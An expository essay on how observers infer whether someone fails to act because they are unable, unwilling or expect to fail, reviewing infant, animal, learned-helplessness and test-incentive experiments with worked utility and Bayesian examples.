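From infancy, people judge what others can do and what they want to do. Psychologists study this by staging scenes in which someone fails to do something, either because they can't or because they don't want to, and checking whether observers react differently to the two. Observers often do when they have seen the person try or already know what the person likes. The neighbor of the woman who stays downstairs hasn't seen her try and doesn't know what she likes.

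### Toys and treats that never arrive

In *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), a woman handed toys to infants. Sometimes she was unwilling to give a toy, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself. At other times she was unable to give it, for example because she dropped it. The infant got no toy in either case, so an infant who responded only to the outcome would have behaved the same in both. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when the woman was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the cases apart.

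A year earlier, *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (Call, Hare and colleagues, 2004) had reported a similar result in chimpanzees, which left sooner and produced more behaviors, such as begging, when a person was unwilling rather than unable to give them food. But according to *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), the twelve chimpanzees begged and made demands more often when the person teased them than when something blocked the food, but not significantly more than when the person was clumsy. They left sooner when teased than when the person was clumsy, but not significantly sooner than when something blocked the food. So neither measure separated the unwilling person from both kinds of unable person, though twelve animals are too few to rule out a difference.

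Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) tested 51 pet dogs in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*. A woman fed each dog through a gap in a transparent partition, then stopped. In one condition she pulled the food away with a "ha-ha!", in another she dropped it with an "oops!", and in a third she found the gap closed and said "oh!". Each time the food ended up on the floor on her side. The dogs had learned that they could walk around the partition, and the researchers expected them to hesitate before approaching food she had deliberately withheld.

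Because some dogs are more patient than others, the researchers added up each dog's waiting time over the three conditions and calculated the share in each. A dog that made no distinction between the conditions would have spent a third of its waiting time in each.

| Why the dog got no food | Average share of waiting time |
|---|---|
| The woman was unwilling | 43% |
| The woman was clumsy | 32% |
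| The gap was closed | 25% |

Dogs also stopped wagging their tails 18 times, 14 of them in the unwilling condition. The difference in behavior is therefore fairly clear, but several things could have caused it. The exclamations may have sounded friendly or unfriendly, and the woman may have given other unintended cues because she knew which condition she was acting out. Many pet dogs have also learned to keep away from food that someone takes back.

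Völter and colleagues removed some of these cues. Their experimenter stayed silent, kept a neutral expression and wore a face mask, and the dogs couldn't get to the food. In this setup, staying near the experimenter suggests that a dog still expects to be fed. The first 48 dogs spent more time near a clumsy experimenter than near a teasing one. They spent the least time nearby when a panel covered the feeding holes, although the experimenter was then just as willing as the clumsy one. A dog estimating its chances of getting food would behave this way whether or not it understood anything about the experimenter's intentions. However, the dogs also sat or lay down more with the teasing experimenter than in either of the other conditions, which fits better with the idea that they understood intentions.

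The researchers then tested whether dogs would use their experience of a person in a new situation. One woman teased another 48 dogs, and a second woman was clumsy with them. Afterward both women stood still while the dogs chose whom to approach, and 47 percent of those that chose went first to the clumsy woman. When the women pointed at different bowls, the dogs picked the clumsy woman's bowl 46 percent of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from chance. The demonstrations may have been too short for the dogs to form a preference, and both women had also fed the dogs successfully in between. Still, the dogs gave no sign of having formed the kind of judgment a helper needs, one that holds from one occasion to the next.

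### What observers respond to

To give the same outcome two different causes, experimenters have to change something else in the scene, and observers may be responding to that change without thinking about what the person wants or is able to do. Researchers disagree about how much of the evidence this explains.

One remedy is to match the experimenter's movements across conditions. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, tested fifteen Tonkean macaques with an experimenter who moved a raisin back and forth in front of a feeding hole. Her gestures and glances were the same whether she was unwilling or unable to give the raisin, but in the unable condition a shutter covered the hole. The monkeys spent 35 percent of the time trying to grab the raisin when she was unwilling and 14 percent when she was unable. They also threatened her more when she was unwilling, although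 threats took up less than half a percent of the time.

Canteloup and Meunier conclude that the monkeys weren't just reading her movements. That seems right, but the shutter creates a new difficulty, because reaching through an open hole is a sensible way to get a raisin whatever the monkey thinks of the person holding it. The researchers accept that the monkeys may have learned only that food behind a barrier is out of reach. Experiments that vary the person's movements can't rule out movement as an explanation, and varying the barrier instead changes what the animal itself can do.

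Some results are harder to explain by simple cues. Canteloup and Meunier describe an experiment in which capuchin monkeys distinguished unwillingness from inability when a human acted out the two cases, but not when inanimate rods did. They also describe a control condition for the chimpanzees, in which the experimenter put the food down and left. If frustration at seeing food out of reach had caused the begging, the chimpanzees should have kept begging. Instead, the chimpanzees begged less and left earlier than when the experimenter stayed.

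Legrain, Destrebecqz and Gevers (2012) asked how much 13-month-old infants need to see to tell unwillingness from inability. A toy could roll down a gutter to the infant, so the experimenter could behave almost identically whether she was unwilling or unable to send it. When she stayed still, the infants behaved the same in both conditions. In a second experiment, she made a movement toward the gutter in both conditions, and the infants looked away more often and for longer when she was unwilling.

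This result bears most directly on the woman who stays downstairs. Infants of this age could use the experimenter's intention only once she had acted on it. An adult neighbor can reason about much more than an infant can, but a person who never approaches the stairs resembles the motionless experimenter, because the neighbor sees neither a failed attempt nor any sign of avoidance.

In an experiment by Gergely and others, summarized by Canteloup and Meunier, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 percent of the infants later used their own heads to switch it on, compared with 21 percent when her hands were occupied. The usual explanation is that infants who saw free hands assumed she had a reason to prefer her head, while the others understood that she had no choice. If so, infants already treat an unused option differently depending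 on whether the person could have used it. However, these infants could see whether the adult's hands were free, whereas a neighbor can't see the state of a person's knees.

Similar findings in animals may have simpler causes. Dogs that watched another dog pull a rod with its paw copied the paw movement if the other dog's mouth was free, but used their own mouths if it was holding a ball. This looked like the infants' reasoning, but Schünemann and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the ball had distracted the watching dogs from the paw movement.

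### Reward minus cost

A theory of how people make such judgments needs to cover cases in which nobody tries anything. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that people assume others weigh the reward of an outcome against the cost of getting it:

$$U = R - C$$

R is how much the person values the outcome, C is how hard the necessary actions are for that person, and U, the *utility*, is R minus C. People expect others to choose the plan with the highest utility, and to do nothing if every plan has negative utility. Because anyone may misjudge, the theory uses the Boltzmann formula with utilities in place of rewards.

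An observer who sees an action A can then reason backward by Bayes' rule:

$$P(C,R \mid A) \propto P(A \mid C,R)\, P(C,R)$$

P(C, R) is how plausible each combination of cost and reward seemed beforehand, and P(A | C, R) is how likely the person would be to act this way if that combination were correct. Robots that learn from demonstrations use the same rule, but they usually infer only the reward. Here the observer also infers the cost, which includes the person's competence.

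The theory describes what people assume about one another, which may differ from how people behave. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare it to the everyday understanding of physics, which is good enough for catching a ball but wrong in many details.

A single choice shows only whether the person found the reward worth the effort. Someone who climbs a wall for a cookie may love cookies or find the wall easy to climb. The theory predicts that some choices are more informative. If a person turns down something easy to get, they probably don't want it, and if they turn down something they badly want, getting it is probably hard for them. If a woman stays downstairs when there are only old suitcases upstairs, that is weak evidence that she can't climb the stairs, but staying there while her grandson is crying upstairs is strong evidence that she can't.

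Infants can do part of this reasoning by ten months. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Spelke and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that attained two goals. The infants used the effort the agent put into its actions to infer which goal it valued more. They could see that effort because the agent acted. It is harder to infer how much effort an action would take when someone never takes it.

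### The cookie and the cracker

Suppose a puppet chooses between a cookie on a tall box and a cracker on a short one, and takes the cracker. It may prefer crackers, or it may be unable to climb the tall box. Let its favorite treat have a utility of 4 and the other treat a utility of 1. For a puppet that can climb, climbing the tall box subtracts 1, and reaching the short one subtracts nothing. A puppet that can climb and prefers cookies therefore gets a utility of 3 from the cookie and 1 from the cracker. With β = 1, it takes the cracker only 12 percent of the time.

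An observer starts by considering four kinds of puppet equally likely. After the puppet takes the cracker, someone puts both treats on the short box, and the puppet takes the cookie.

| Kind of puppet | Chance of taking the low cracker | Probability after the first choice | Probability after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers cookies, can climb | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| Prefers cookies, cannot climb | 100% | 32% | 82% |
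| Prefers crackers, can climb | 98% | 32% | 4% |
| Prefers crackers, cannot climb | 100% | 32% | 4% |

The first choice nearly rules out one kind of puppet and leaves the other three about equally likely, so the probability that the puppet can't climb rises only from 50 to 64 percent. The second choice raises it to 86 percent. After the cookie was moved down, the puppet no longer had to climb to reach it, so the observer could see what the puppet wanted.

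If the puppet had instead taken the cracker again on the second choice, the observer would be 97 percent sure that it prefers crackers, but the probability that it can't climb would fall back to 52 percent, almost where it started. A puppet that prefers crackers has no reason to climb, whether or not it can. Showing that a person doesn't want an option therefore doesn't show whether they are able to take it, although it is easy to infer "she could if she wanted to" from "she doesn't want to".

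The 86 percent also depends on how much effort climbing is assumed to take. If it takes 4 units rather than 1, a puppet that can climb and prefers cookies takes the low cracker 73 percent of the time, and the same two choices give a probability of only 57 percent that the puppet can't climb. Adding another explanation also lowers the probability. If climbing takes 1 unit again, but half of the puppets that can climb and prefer cookies have orders to stay off the tall box, the probability of inability is 63 percent.

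### Children as observers and experimenters

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind with 96 children aged 5 and 6. They described the procedures and results in a conference paper, *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (2014), and then in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015).

The first experiment tested whether children consider effort when they judge what someone likes. The children learned that a puppet, Ernie, climbed a short box easily but got out of breath on a tall one. When a banana and a slice of watermelon were both on the short box, Ernie chose the banana. When the banana was on the tall box, he chose the watermelon. He had picked each fruit once, so children who only counted choices had no reason to favor either. Twelve of 16 said that Ernie liked the banana more. In a control condition,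 the fruit lay on the table beside the boxes, so Ernie never had to climb, and only 7 of 16 children chose the corresponding fruit.

In the second experiment the children had to judge ability. They learned that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. With both treats on the short box, each puppet took the cookie. When the experimenter moved the cookie to the tall box, each took the cracker without trying to climb.

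Twelve of 16 children said Cookie Monster was the one who couldn't climb. A second group saw a version with clovers and daisies in which Grover had the strong preference, and 13 of 16 named Grover. This rules out the possibility that children simply thought Cookie Monster was unfit.

In the cookie example, a Cookie Monster who could climb would settle for the cracker 12 percent of the time. A Grover who could climb would take it 73 percent of the time, because he likes both treats equally and the cracker requires no effort. So if exactly one of them can't climb, the probability that it is Cookie Monster is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or 86 percent.

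This is good evidence that young children can infer inability from inaction. If all 16 children in a group had been guessing, 12 or more would have been right only about 4 percent of the time, and the two groups together gave 25 right answers out of 32. But the children had a lot of help. The experimenter told them what each puppet liked, repeated it, and corrected children who got it wrong. She also told them that one puppet couldn't climb, so they only had to choose between two names. An observer without that information would have to consider that both puppets might be able to climb, or neither.

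In the third and fourth experiments, children were asked to design a test. In the third, each child learned which of two treats a puppet preferred. The child also learned that nobody knew whether the puppet could climb the tall box. The experimenter gave the child both treats and asked where to put them to find out. Fourteen of the 16 children put the puppet's favorite on the tall box.

An observer can learn much about whether a puppet can climb only when its favorite is on the tall box. When the favorite is on the short box, the puppet has no reason to climb. In the numerical example, a puppet that can climb takes the low favorite 98 percent of the time, and one that can't always takes it. When the favorite is on the tall box, a puppet that can climb goes up 88 percent of the time, and one that can't never does. Seeing the puppet climb therefore proves that it can. If it stays down, the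 probability that it can't climb rises from 50 to 89 percent.

Children might have put the favorite up high just because parents often keep treats out of reach, so in the fourth experiment the experimenter placed the treats and the children chose which puppet to test. Cookie Monster preferred cookies, Grover preferred crackers, and one of the two could climb. The experimenter put a cookie on a tall box and a cracker on a short one, and 12 of 16 children chose the puppet whose favorite was on the tall box. A habit of putting treats up high can't explain this choice, although a child might still have matched each puppet to its favorite food without thinking about what the test would reveal.

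A daughter could test her mother in the same way, by leaving upstairs something her mother really wants, and some robots run comparable tests. But the daughter has to know what her mother wants. In all four experiments, the children knew either how hard the actions were for the agent or what the agent preferred, and had to work out the other. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say they don't know whether children can infer both at once, or whether they can handle finer differences in ability than whether someone can climb.

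### When two people refuse

Someone who does not help may be unwilling or unable, and others judge them differently depending on which it is. Suppose a shopper ignores a child who is struggling to reach a high shelf. People will judge the shopper more harshly if he is a basketball player than if he is under five feet tall. Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2013) used this example in *Not so innocent* to introduce an experiment with toddlers.

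Two puppets showed children how to make a toy play music by pressing a button. One succeeded on the first press, and the other needed six to eight attempts. Of 16 toddlers who then chose a puppet to play with, 15 picked the competent one. In a second experiment, a parent asked each puppet for help with the toy, and both said "No!" Twelve of 16 two-year-olds still wanted to play with the competent puppet, while three-year-olds split evenly.

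A toddler's choice of playmate can reflect both skill and kindness. The journal version, *Not So Innocent* (2015), separates the two. After both puppets had refused, toddlers still preferred to play with the competent puppet but judged the less competent one nicer. The refusals had reversed their judgment of niceness, since toddlers judged the competent puppet nicer when neither had refused.

The same refusal can imply different things about how much a puppet values helping, depending on how much effort helping takes. Suppose helping takes 1 unit of effort for the competent puppet and 7 for the other, about one unit per press, and each refuses because it values helping less than the effort required. If every value from 0 to 10 was equally likely before the refusal, the competent puppet's value must lie between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, while the other puppet's must lie between 0 and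 7, with an average of 3.5.

This result goes further than the experiments with teasing and clumsy adults because both puppets refused in the same way. The toddlers could not tell the motives apart from the refusals alone and had to rely on what they had seen earlier. But that evidence was strong, since they had just watched each puppet use the same toy, and one took longer, made more attempts and stopped to study the button. A neighbor would have comparable evidence only after watching the woman climb other stairs.

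### How adults judge, and whether they are right

Researchers have tested the theory by showing adults a figure moving across many maps, with different routes and layouts. The figure has to get from one side to the other over two kinds of ground, and can pick up packages on the way. The adults judge how hard each kind of ground is for the figure and how much it values each package.

Varying the maps lets an observer infer effort and reward together. If the figure is choosing well and walks across five blue squares to avoid three pink ones, crossing a pink square must take more than 5/3 as much effort as crossing a blue one. If it then crosses two extra blue squares to fetch a package, the package must be worth more to it than the effort of crossing those two squares. Each new map narrows the range of possible values a little further.

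When the figure never crosses a kind of ground, each detour shows that crossing would take more effort than the detour, but not how much more. An observer therefore can't tell exhausting ground from impassable ground unless some map has a reward large enough to make crossing the exhausting ground worthwhile.

*The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* reports that a model that infers both costs and rewards matched people's judgments better than models that infer only a goal. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (2020) extends the model to longer episodes with several objects and reports that it predicts with quantitative accuracy how people infer costs and rewards.

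A close fit means that the model predicts what observers will conclude. These experiments could not show whether observers are right. Cookie Monster is a puppet whose climbing ability exists only in the experimenter's story, so a child's answer was correct only in the sense that it followed from that story. Testing whether people judge ability accurately would require comparing their judgments with what real people managed when they tried.

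Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that common-sense psychology must be broadly right, since people understand one another more often than not. That is plausible for ordinary errands, which most people find similarly easy. They add that it is likely to fail when people assume that others find a task as easy as they do, and so mistake someone who couldn't help for someone who refused. A person who runs up the stairs easily may make this mistake about a neighbor who can't, much as robots do when they overestimate a clumsy user. If all observers share the assumption, they will all reach the same wrong judgment.

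People also act on how hard they expect a task to be, which may differ from how hard it is. Four-year-olds understand that people can similarly be wrong about how much they will like something. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck". When asked which puppet had never seen these fruits before, the children picked the one that said "yuck", presumably because they inferred that it had not known what it would like.

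Expected effort can also differ from actual effort. Suppose the woman hurt her knee on the stairs two years ago and has avoided them since. She expects the climb to take 10 units of effort, but her knee has healed and it would now take only 1. Whenever going upstairs is worth more than 1 unit of effort to her but less than 10, she will stay down. An observer who reasons perfectly from her behavior will infer that the climb takes a lot of effort. This accurately describes what she expects, but she would succeed if she tried.

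## Experiments on learned helplessness

A person who could climb the stairs may not try because they expect to fail. Researchers studying learned helplessness deliberately produce this kind of inaction in animals and people, in situations where the researchers know that acting would work.

### Shocks a dog could not stop

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped each dog in the first group into a harness and gave it 64 electric shocks, which it could stop by pressing a panel beside its head. The second, "yoked" group received 64 shocks in the same harness, but pressing the panel did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the corresponding shock had lasted, on average, for the first group. The third group received no shocks in the harness.

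The researchers then tested every dog in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. They waited a day before testing dogs that had been in the harness. Each dog had ten trials, in which the lights dimmed ten seconds before a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier before it started, or end it by jumping afterward. Otherwise, the shock lasted 50 seconds.

| Shocks in the harness | Dogs that failed to escape at least nine times | Average failures in ten trials |
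|---|---|---|
| The dog could stop them | 0 of 8 | 2.63 |
| The dog could not stop them | 6 of 8 | 7.25 |
| None | 1 of 8 | 2.25 |

Both groups of shocked dogs received the same amount of shock, so the difference between them must come from whether a dog's own action ended it. If Seligman and Maier had compared only shocked and unshocked dogs, pain, exhaustion or injury could have explained the failures. If control had made no difference, all six of the dogs that failed so badly would have been in the yoked group only about once in 290 times.

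The researchers excluded two dogs that never learned to press the panel, which is a flaw because it may have removed poor learners from that group alone. But even if both had failed in the box, 2 of 10 dogs in that group would have failed, compared with 6 of 8 in the other.

### Ruling out weak legs and weak motives

The passive dogs could jump. *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding* (Overmier and Seligman, 1967) reports that some dogs that endured the shocks jumped the barrier between trials, or at the end of the session to get out of the box.

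To test whether the dogs had become used to shock, Overmier and Seligman made the shock in the box about 40 percent stronger for eight dogs. These dogs failed on 54 of 80 trials, compared with 68 of 80 for similar dogs at the usual strength. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few dogs the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Dogs that the researchers had temporarily paralyzed during the harness shocks also failed to escape the next day, which is evidence against the idea that the dogs had learned some posture in the harness that eased the pain and later kept them from jumping.

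Other scientists proposed that uncontrollable shock uses up a chemical messenger that animals need in order to move, which would make helplessness a physical inability. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz (2000), in *From Helplessness to Hope*, describe a test of this idea in which animals could escape only by holding back a movement. Animals with a history of uncontrollable stress kept making the movement and failed to escape. Sluggishness can't explain this failure, although such animals often do move less.

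Effort also seems to matter. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), earlier inescapable shock made rats worse at escaping when escape required three bar presses, but not when it required fewer.

### Removing the barrier

Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, worked with four yoked dogs that were still failing a week after their first test. They removed the barrier, leaving only a low divider to step over, and called "Here, boy" from the safe side. One dog began to cross reliably after 20 trials, but the other three stayed silent and motionless.

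The researchers then tied leashes to these three dogs and pulled them to the safe side during each trial. The dogs began to cross on their own after 20, 35 and 50 such trials. All four dogs then escaped or avoided the shock on every remaining trial, even after the barrier was back at shoulder height.

The study had only four dogs and no untreated group, so it can't show exactly what cured them. They may have learned that crossing worked, or the pulling may just have got them moving. A single success was often not enough, since yoked dogs sometimes jumped the barrier, ended the shock, and then sat through the next one. But Seligman and Maier found that dogs were protected from becoming passive if they had learned to escape in the box before receiving inescapable shocks in the harness.

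### Experiments with people

Hiroto (1974, *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*) adapted the design for 96 students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. First, some students could stop the tone by pressing a button, some had a button that did nothing, and some skipped this stage. All of them then tried to stop the tone by sliding a knob to one end of a box. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the 18 trials, while those whose button had worked failed on 13 percent and those who had skipped the first stage failed on 11 percent.

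Hiroto did not match the amount of noise between the two groups. Students without control heard five seconds of it on each trial, while students with control heard 1.4 seconds on average. Both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which is somewhat reassuring, but matching the noise would have been much better. The correct end of the box also switched after each trial, so a student could fail by leaving the knob alone or by sliding it the wrong way.

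Before the knob test, Hiroto told half of the students that success depended on skill and the other half that they would be guessing. The students who expected to guess prevented the tone on an average of 3.2 trials, compared with 6.1 for the others. So instructions can make people less effective even without a bad experience, though the number of complete failures did not differ between the groups.

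Hiroto and Seligman (1975) ran four experiments in which students first faced either inescapable noise or unsolvable problems, and then had to escape noise or solve anagrams. They found helplessness in all four combinations. But when Roth and Bootzin (1974) gave students random feedback on a learning task, the students later made more attempts to control an unpleasant event than the comparison group did. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* (Song and Vilares, 2021) notes that the impairment appears in some tests but not others, and sometimes does not carry over to a new situation. The effect in people is probably real, but it is much less dependable than Hiroto's percentages suggest.

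One reason may be that people ask themselves why they failed. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, argue that their explanation determines how widely the helplessness spreads and how long it lasts. A student who blames a broken button has no reason to expect trouble with anagrams, but one who blames their own stupidity does.

A more basic weakness, which Maier and colleagues acknowledge, is that very few early human studies measured what people expected. Researchers inferred the expectation from the inaction it was supposed to explain. In *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, ten volunteers reported feeling more helpless and less in control after noise they couldn't stop than after noise they could. That supports part of the theory, although people can feel helpless and still act.

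### What is learned may be control

According to the original theory, a yoked dog learns that the shock is equally likely to stop whether or not the dog does anything. It expects the same in the box, so it stops trying.

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed this account. They now hold that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged aversive events, and that animals learn instead that they can control such events. The experiment with three groups of dogs fits both versions. Out of ten trials, yoked dogs failed five more than unshocked dogs. In the original theory, they failed more because they had learned that nothing worked. In the revised theory, the shocks themselves caused the extra failures, and the dogs that could stop the shocks avoided this effect because they had learned that they had control.

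*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence for the revision, which comes from the brains of rats, mostly males. In these experiments, one rat can stop shocks to its tail by turning a wheel. Its yoked partner has no control, but receives shocks that start and stop at the same moments. Prolonged shock strongly activates the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that releases serotonin, which leads to passivity and greater fear. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the cluster's activity.

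Researchers tested this by switching off that part of the cortex in rats that had control. These rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, but later failed to escape in a new box, as yoked rats do. When researchers activated the same area in rats without control, those rats later escaped well, even though they had had every opportunity to learn that nothing they did mattered.

This is strong evidence about a circuit in male rats. Control did not protect female rats, although they learned to use the wheel as well as males did. Some effects of shock, such as a weaker preference for sugar water, appeared in male rats whether or not they had control. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revision, argues that the evidence for it is still insufficient.

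The earlier results with dogs are also mixed. Dogs first tested 48 hours after the shocks escaped about as well as unshocked dogs, which is consistent with the shocks causing a temporary brain state. But five of the six yoked dogs that failed in the box a day after being shocked in the harness still failed every trial a week later, perhaps because they had learned something about the box.

The two theories suggest different explanations for why a person does not act. If the original theory holds for people, one would look for a history of failed efforts and a belief that effort is useless. If the revised theory holds, a long stretch of pain or hardship could be enough to explain the inaction. The person might have no particular belief about failing, and might only lack the experience of having made things better.

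Both accounts imply that relief alone may not help. On average, the yoked dogs' shocks ended as soon as those of the dogs with a working panel, but nothing the yoked dogs did made them end. A helper who solves every problem for a person may put that person in a similar position, though none of these experiments tested that.

### A third explanation for doing nothing

By the definitions used so far, a yoked dog is able to escape, because it would get away if it jumped, and it badly wants the shock to stop. Someone who saw only the test in the box might still conclude that the dog had weak legs or did not mind the shock. Calling it unwilling because it doesn't think jumping is worth the effort would put it in the same category as a dog that is comfortable where it is.

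The formula for reward minus cost from the previous section can include expectations. If p is the person's own estimate of the chance that an action will work, its expected utility is

$$U = pR - C$$

Suppose going upstairs is worth 4 units to the woman who stays downstairs, and climbing takes 1 unit of effort. If she is sure of success, the climb has a utility of 3 and she goes. If she gives herself a 20 percent chance, its utility is −0.2 and she stays. She would also stay on that occasion if she were sure of success but either going upstairs were worth only 0.8 units or the climb took 4.2 units of effort, because the utility would again be −0.2.

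Making the goal more attractive does not reliably show whether she can't climb or only expects to fail. If she thinks she has a 20 percent chance of success, being upstairs must be worth more than 5 units before she will try. At 1 percent, it must be worth more than 100. If she thinks she has no chance, no reward will get her upstairs, and the same is true of someone who can't climb.

Learned helplessness weakens the test that children devised with the puppets, in which they put the favorite treat on the tall box. There was an 89 percent probability that a puppet that stayed down was unable to climb. If half of the puppets that can climb are sure they can't, and so never try, that probability drops to 64 percent.

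Low expectations, much like carelessness in the hallway, lower an empowerment score based on a goal-conditioned policy, but not one based on a list of the movements a body can make. The list makes it clearer that a passive dog does not need a lower barrier.

Seligman and Maier also suggest that yoked dogs are slower to connect a jump with the relief that follows it. If so, these dogs can jump, but they have partly lost the ability to learn that jumping works.

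### Telling the three apart

An observer who can intervene has several ways to distinguish inability, lack of desire and low expectations. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true.

| What the observer does | Physically unable | Does not want the outcome | Expects to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides the outcome with no action needed | Welcomes it | Shows little interest | Welcomes it |
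| Watches for the same movement in other settings | Never makes it | May make it | May make it |
| Makes the outcome more valuable | No change | Starts to act | Little or no change |
| Makes the action easier | Acts once it is easy enough | No change | May not change |
| Guides the person through repeated successes | Still can't do it alone | Can do it alone but doesn't | Starts to act alone |

No single row clearly separates all three explanations, but a combination can. The dogs' distress when the shocks began showed that they wanted relief, and their jumps between trials showed that they could clear the barrier. Low expectations were therefore the most likely explanation, and the recovery of the dogs on leashes supported it.

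With people, an observer can also ask how likely they think they are to succeed. The woman could estimate her chance of reaching the top of the stairs, then try several times with someone beside her. If she says one in five and succeeds nine times out of ten, her estimate was too low, at least for climbing with company. If that estimate was what had kept her downstairs, she should then start going up on her own.

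Her estimate might also be right. Someone whose knees give way should expect to fail, so low expectations and inability can occur together. Repeated practice can also strengthen her legs, so that she starts to climb because her ability has changed and not just her expectations. A physiotherapist could check this by measuring her leg strength before and after the practice. The same precaution applies to people who have stopped using an arm after a stroke.

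## Experiments that pay people to try or make them try

To find out whether someone can do something, an observer can first make sure they want to. Some experimenters pay people for succeeding. Others remove the easier alternative, so people have to use the option they usually don't choose. If an ability appears under these conditions, the person may have had it all along but lacked a reason to use it or expected to fail. If nothing changes, inability becomes more likely, but how much more depends on how strong the incentive or pressure was.

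Suppose someone offers the woman who stays downstairs a prize for climbing. In the earlier calculation, staying down was worth 1 to her, going up was worth 0, and β was 5. If she can climb, she will go up 99 percent of the time for a prize worth 2. So if she stays down, a neighbor who began with even odds should be 99 percent sure she can't climb. For a prize worth 0.5, she would go up only 8 percent of the time even if she could climb, so if she stayed down, the neighbor should be only 52 percent sure she can't. But the neighbor doesn't know what a prize is worth to her.

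### Paying students just before a test

Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) asked in *Measuring Success in Education* whether American students do poorly in international comparisons partly because they don't try. Tenth-graders at two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from past rounds of PISA. PISA is an international assessment of 15-year-olds that has no consequences for those who take it.

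Just before the 25-minute test, the researchers gave about half of the students an envelope containing $25, or a similar amount in yuan, and told them they would lose $1 for every question they got wrong or left blank. They chose the students or classes at random. Because the offer was a surprise, students couldn't study harder for it, so any gain had to come from what they did during the test.

According to Gneezy's 2018 registration of the trial, unpaid students averaged 10.22 correct answers in the United States and 20.50 in Shanghai. Payment raised the U.S. average by 1.34 correct answers, or about 0.24 standard deviations, and made no detectable difference in Shanghai.

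In an earlier version of the study (Gneezy and colleagues, 2017), the American gain came from students attempting more questions and answering them more accurately. Unpaid American students left more and more questions blank toward the end of the test. Payment raised the share attempted in the second half by about 10 percentage points. Paid students also got a larger share of their attempted questions right, by about 4 percentage points, so they were doing more than filling blanks with guesses.

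A simple model explains why payment might help one group and not the other. A student chooses the effort *e* that maximizes

$$(m + p)\,e - c(e)$$

Here *m* is the student's own motivation, *p* is the payment for each unit of effort, and *c(e)* is how burdensome effort *e* is. Suppose c(e) = e³/3, so that each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The student then does best by choosing an effort equal to the square root of m + p. A payment of 3 per unit raises effort from 1 to 2 for a student with m = 1, but only from 3 to about 3.46 for a student with m = 9.

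On this account, the students in Shanghai barely responded because they were already working hard. But this inference depends on how the burden grows with effort. If c(e) = e²/2, the best effort is m + p, and the same payment adds 3 units to both students' effort. The Shanghai students also had fewer questions left to get right. Gneezy and colleagues doubted in 2017 that this explained their result, because the best school in Shanghai had the largest gain there. But results for parts of the Shanghai sample were unstable. In 2017, payment seemed to add 1.13 correct answers for boys there, but the estimate fell to 0.07 after the researchers tested more students in 2018.

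The most useful result for judging ability is the comparison between stronger and weaker American students. The researchers predicted each student's score from an earlier exam and background information. Students with a predicted score of about 10.7 or more gained 2.45 correct answers when paid. Students with lower predicted scores gained 0.76, which could be due to chance. Yet payment led students at all levels to attempt about one more question. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that the weaker students also tried harder but couldn't do the mathematics.

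This is a sensible reading, because the study recorded attempts as well as successes, but the evidence for it is only moderate. The two gains differ by 1.69 questions, with a standard error of roughly 0.9, and the researchers used the same data to choose the cutoff. Some students may have had low predicted scores because they hadn't tried on the earlier exam either.

Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same boost on the actual 2012 PISA would have moved the United States from 36th to about 19th in mathematics. That estimate compares paid American students with unpaid students everywhere else, some of whom would presumably also have scored higher if paid.

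### The dispute over IQ scores

Psychologists have long debated whether low IQ scores partly reflect low effort. Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, combined experiments that randomly assigned people to take intelligence tests with or without a reward. Across 46 samples and 2,008 people, rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average scores and 0.26 in the others. Large rewards appeared to raise scores much more than small ones.

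Duckworth and colleagues concluded that a high score requires both ability and effort, but a low score can come from a lack of either. A high score is therefore more reliable evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. This conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

The numbers turned out to be unreliable. Almost a quarter of the data came from a 1978 study, co-written by the psychologist Stephen Breuning, which reported that prizes such as record albums and portable radios raised students' IQ scores. In 1987 a US government investigation found that Breuning had fabricated results in other work. In *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, Warne (2025) describes gathering evidence that the 1978 study was also fraudulent and asking the journal to retract it, which it did.

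Duckworth and her coauthors then reanalyzed their data without that study. The effect shrank, and all four of their tests now detected signs of *publication bias*, which occurs when studies with large effects are more likely to be published. They retracted the paper in May 2025 (Retraction Watch, *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report*, 2025).

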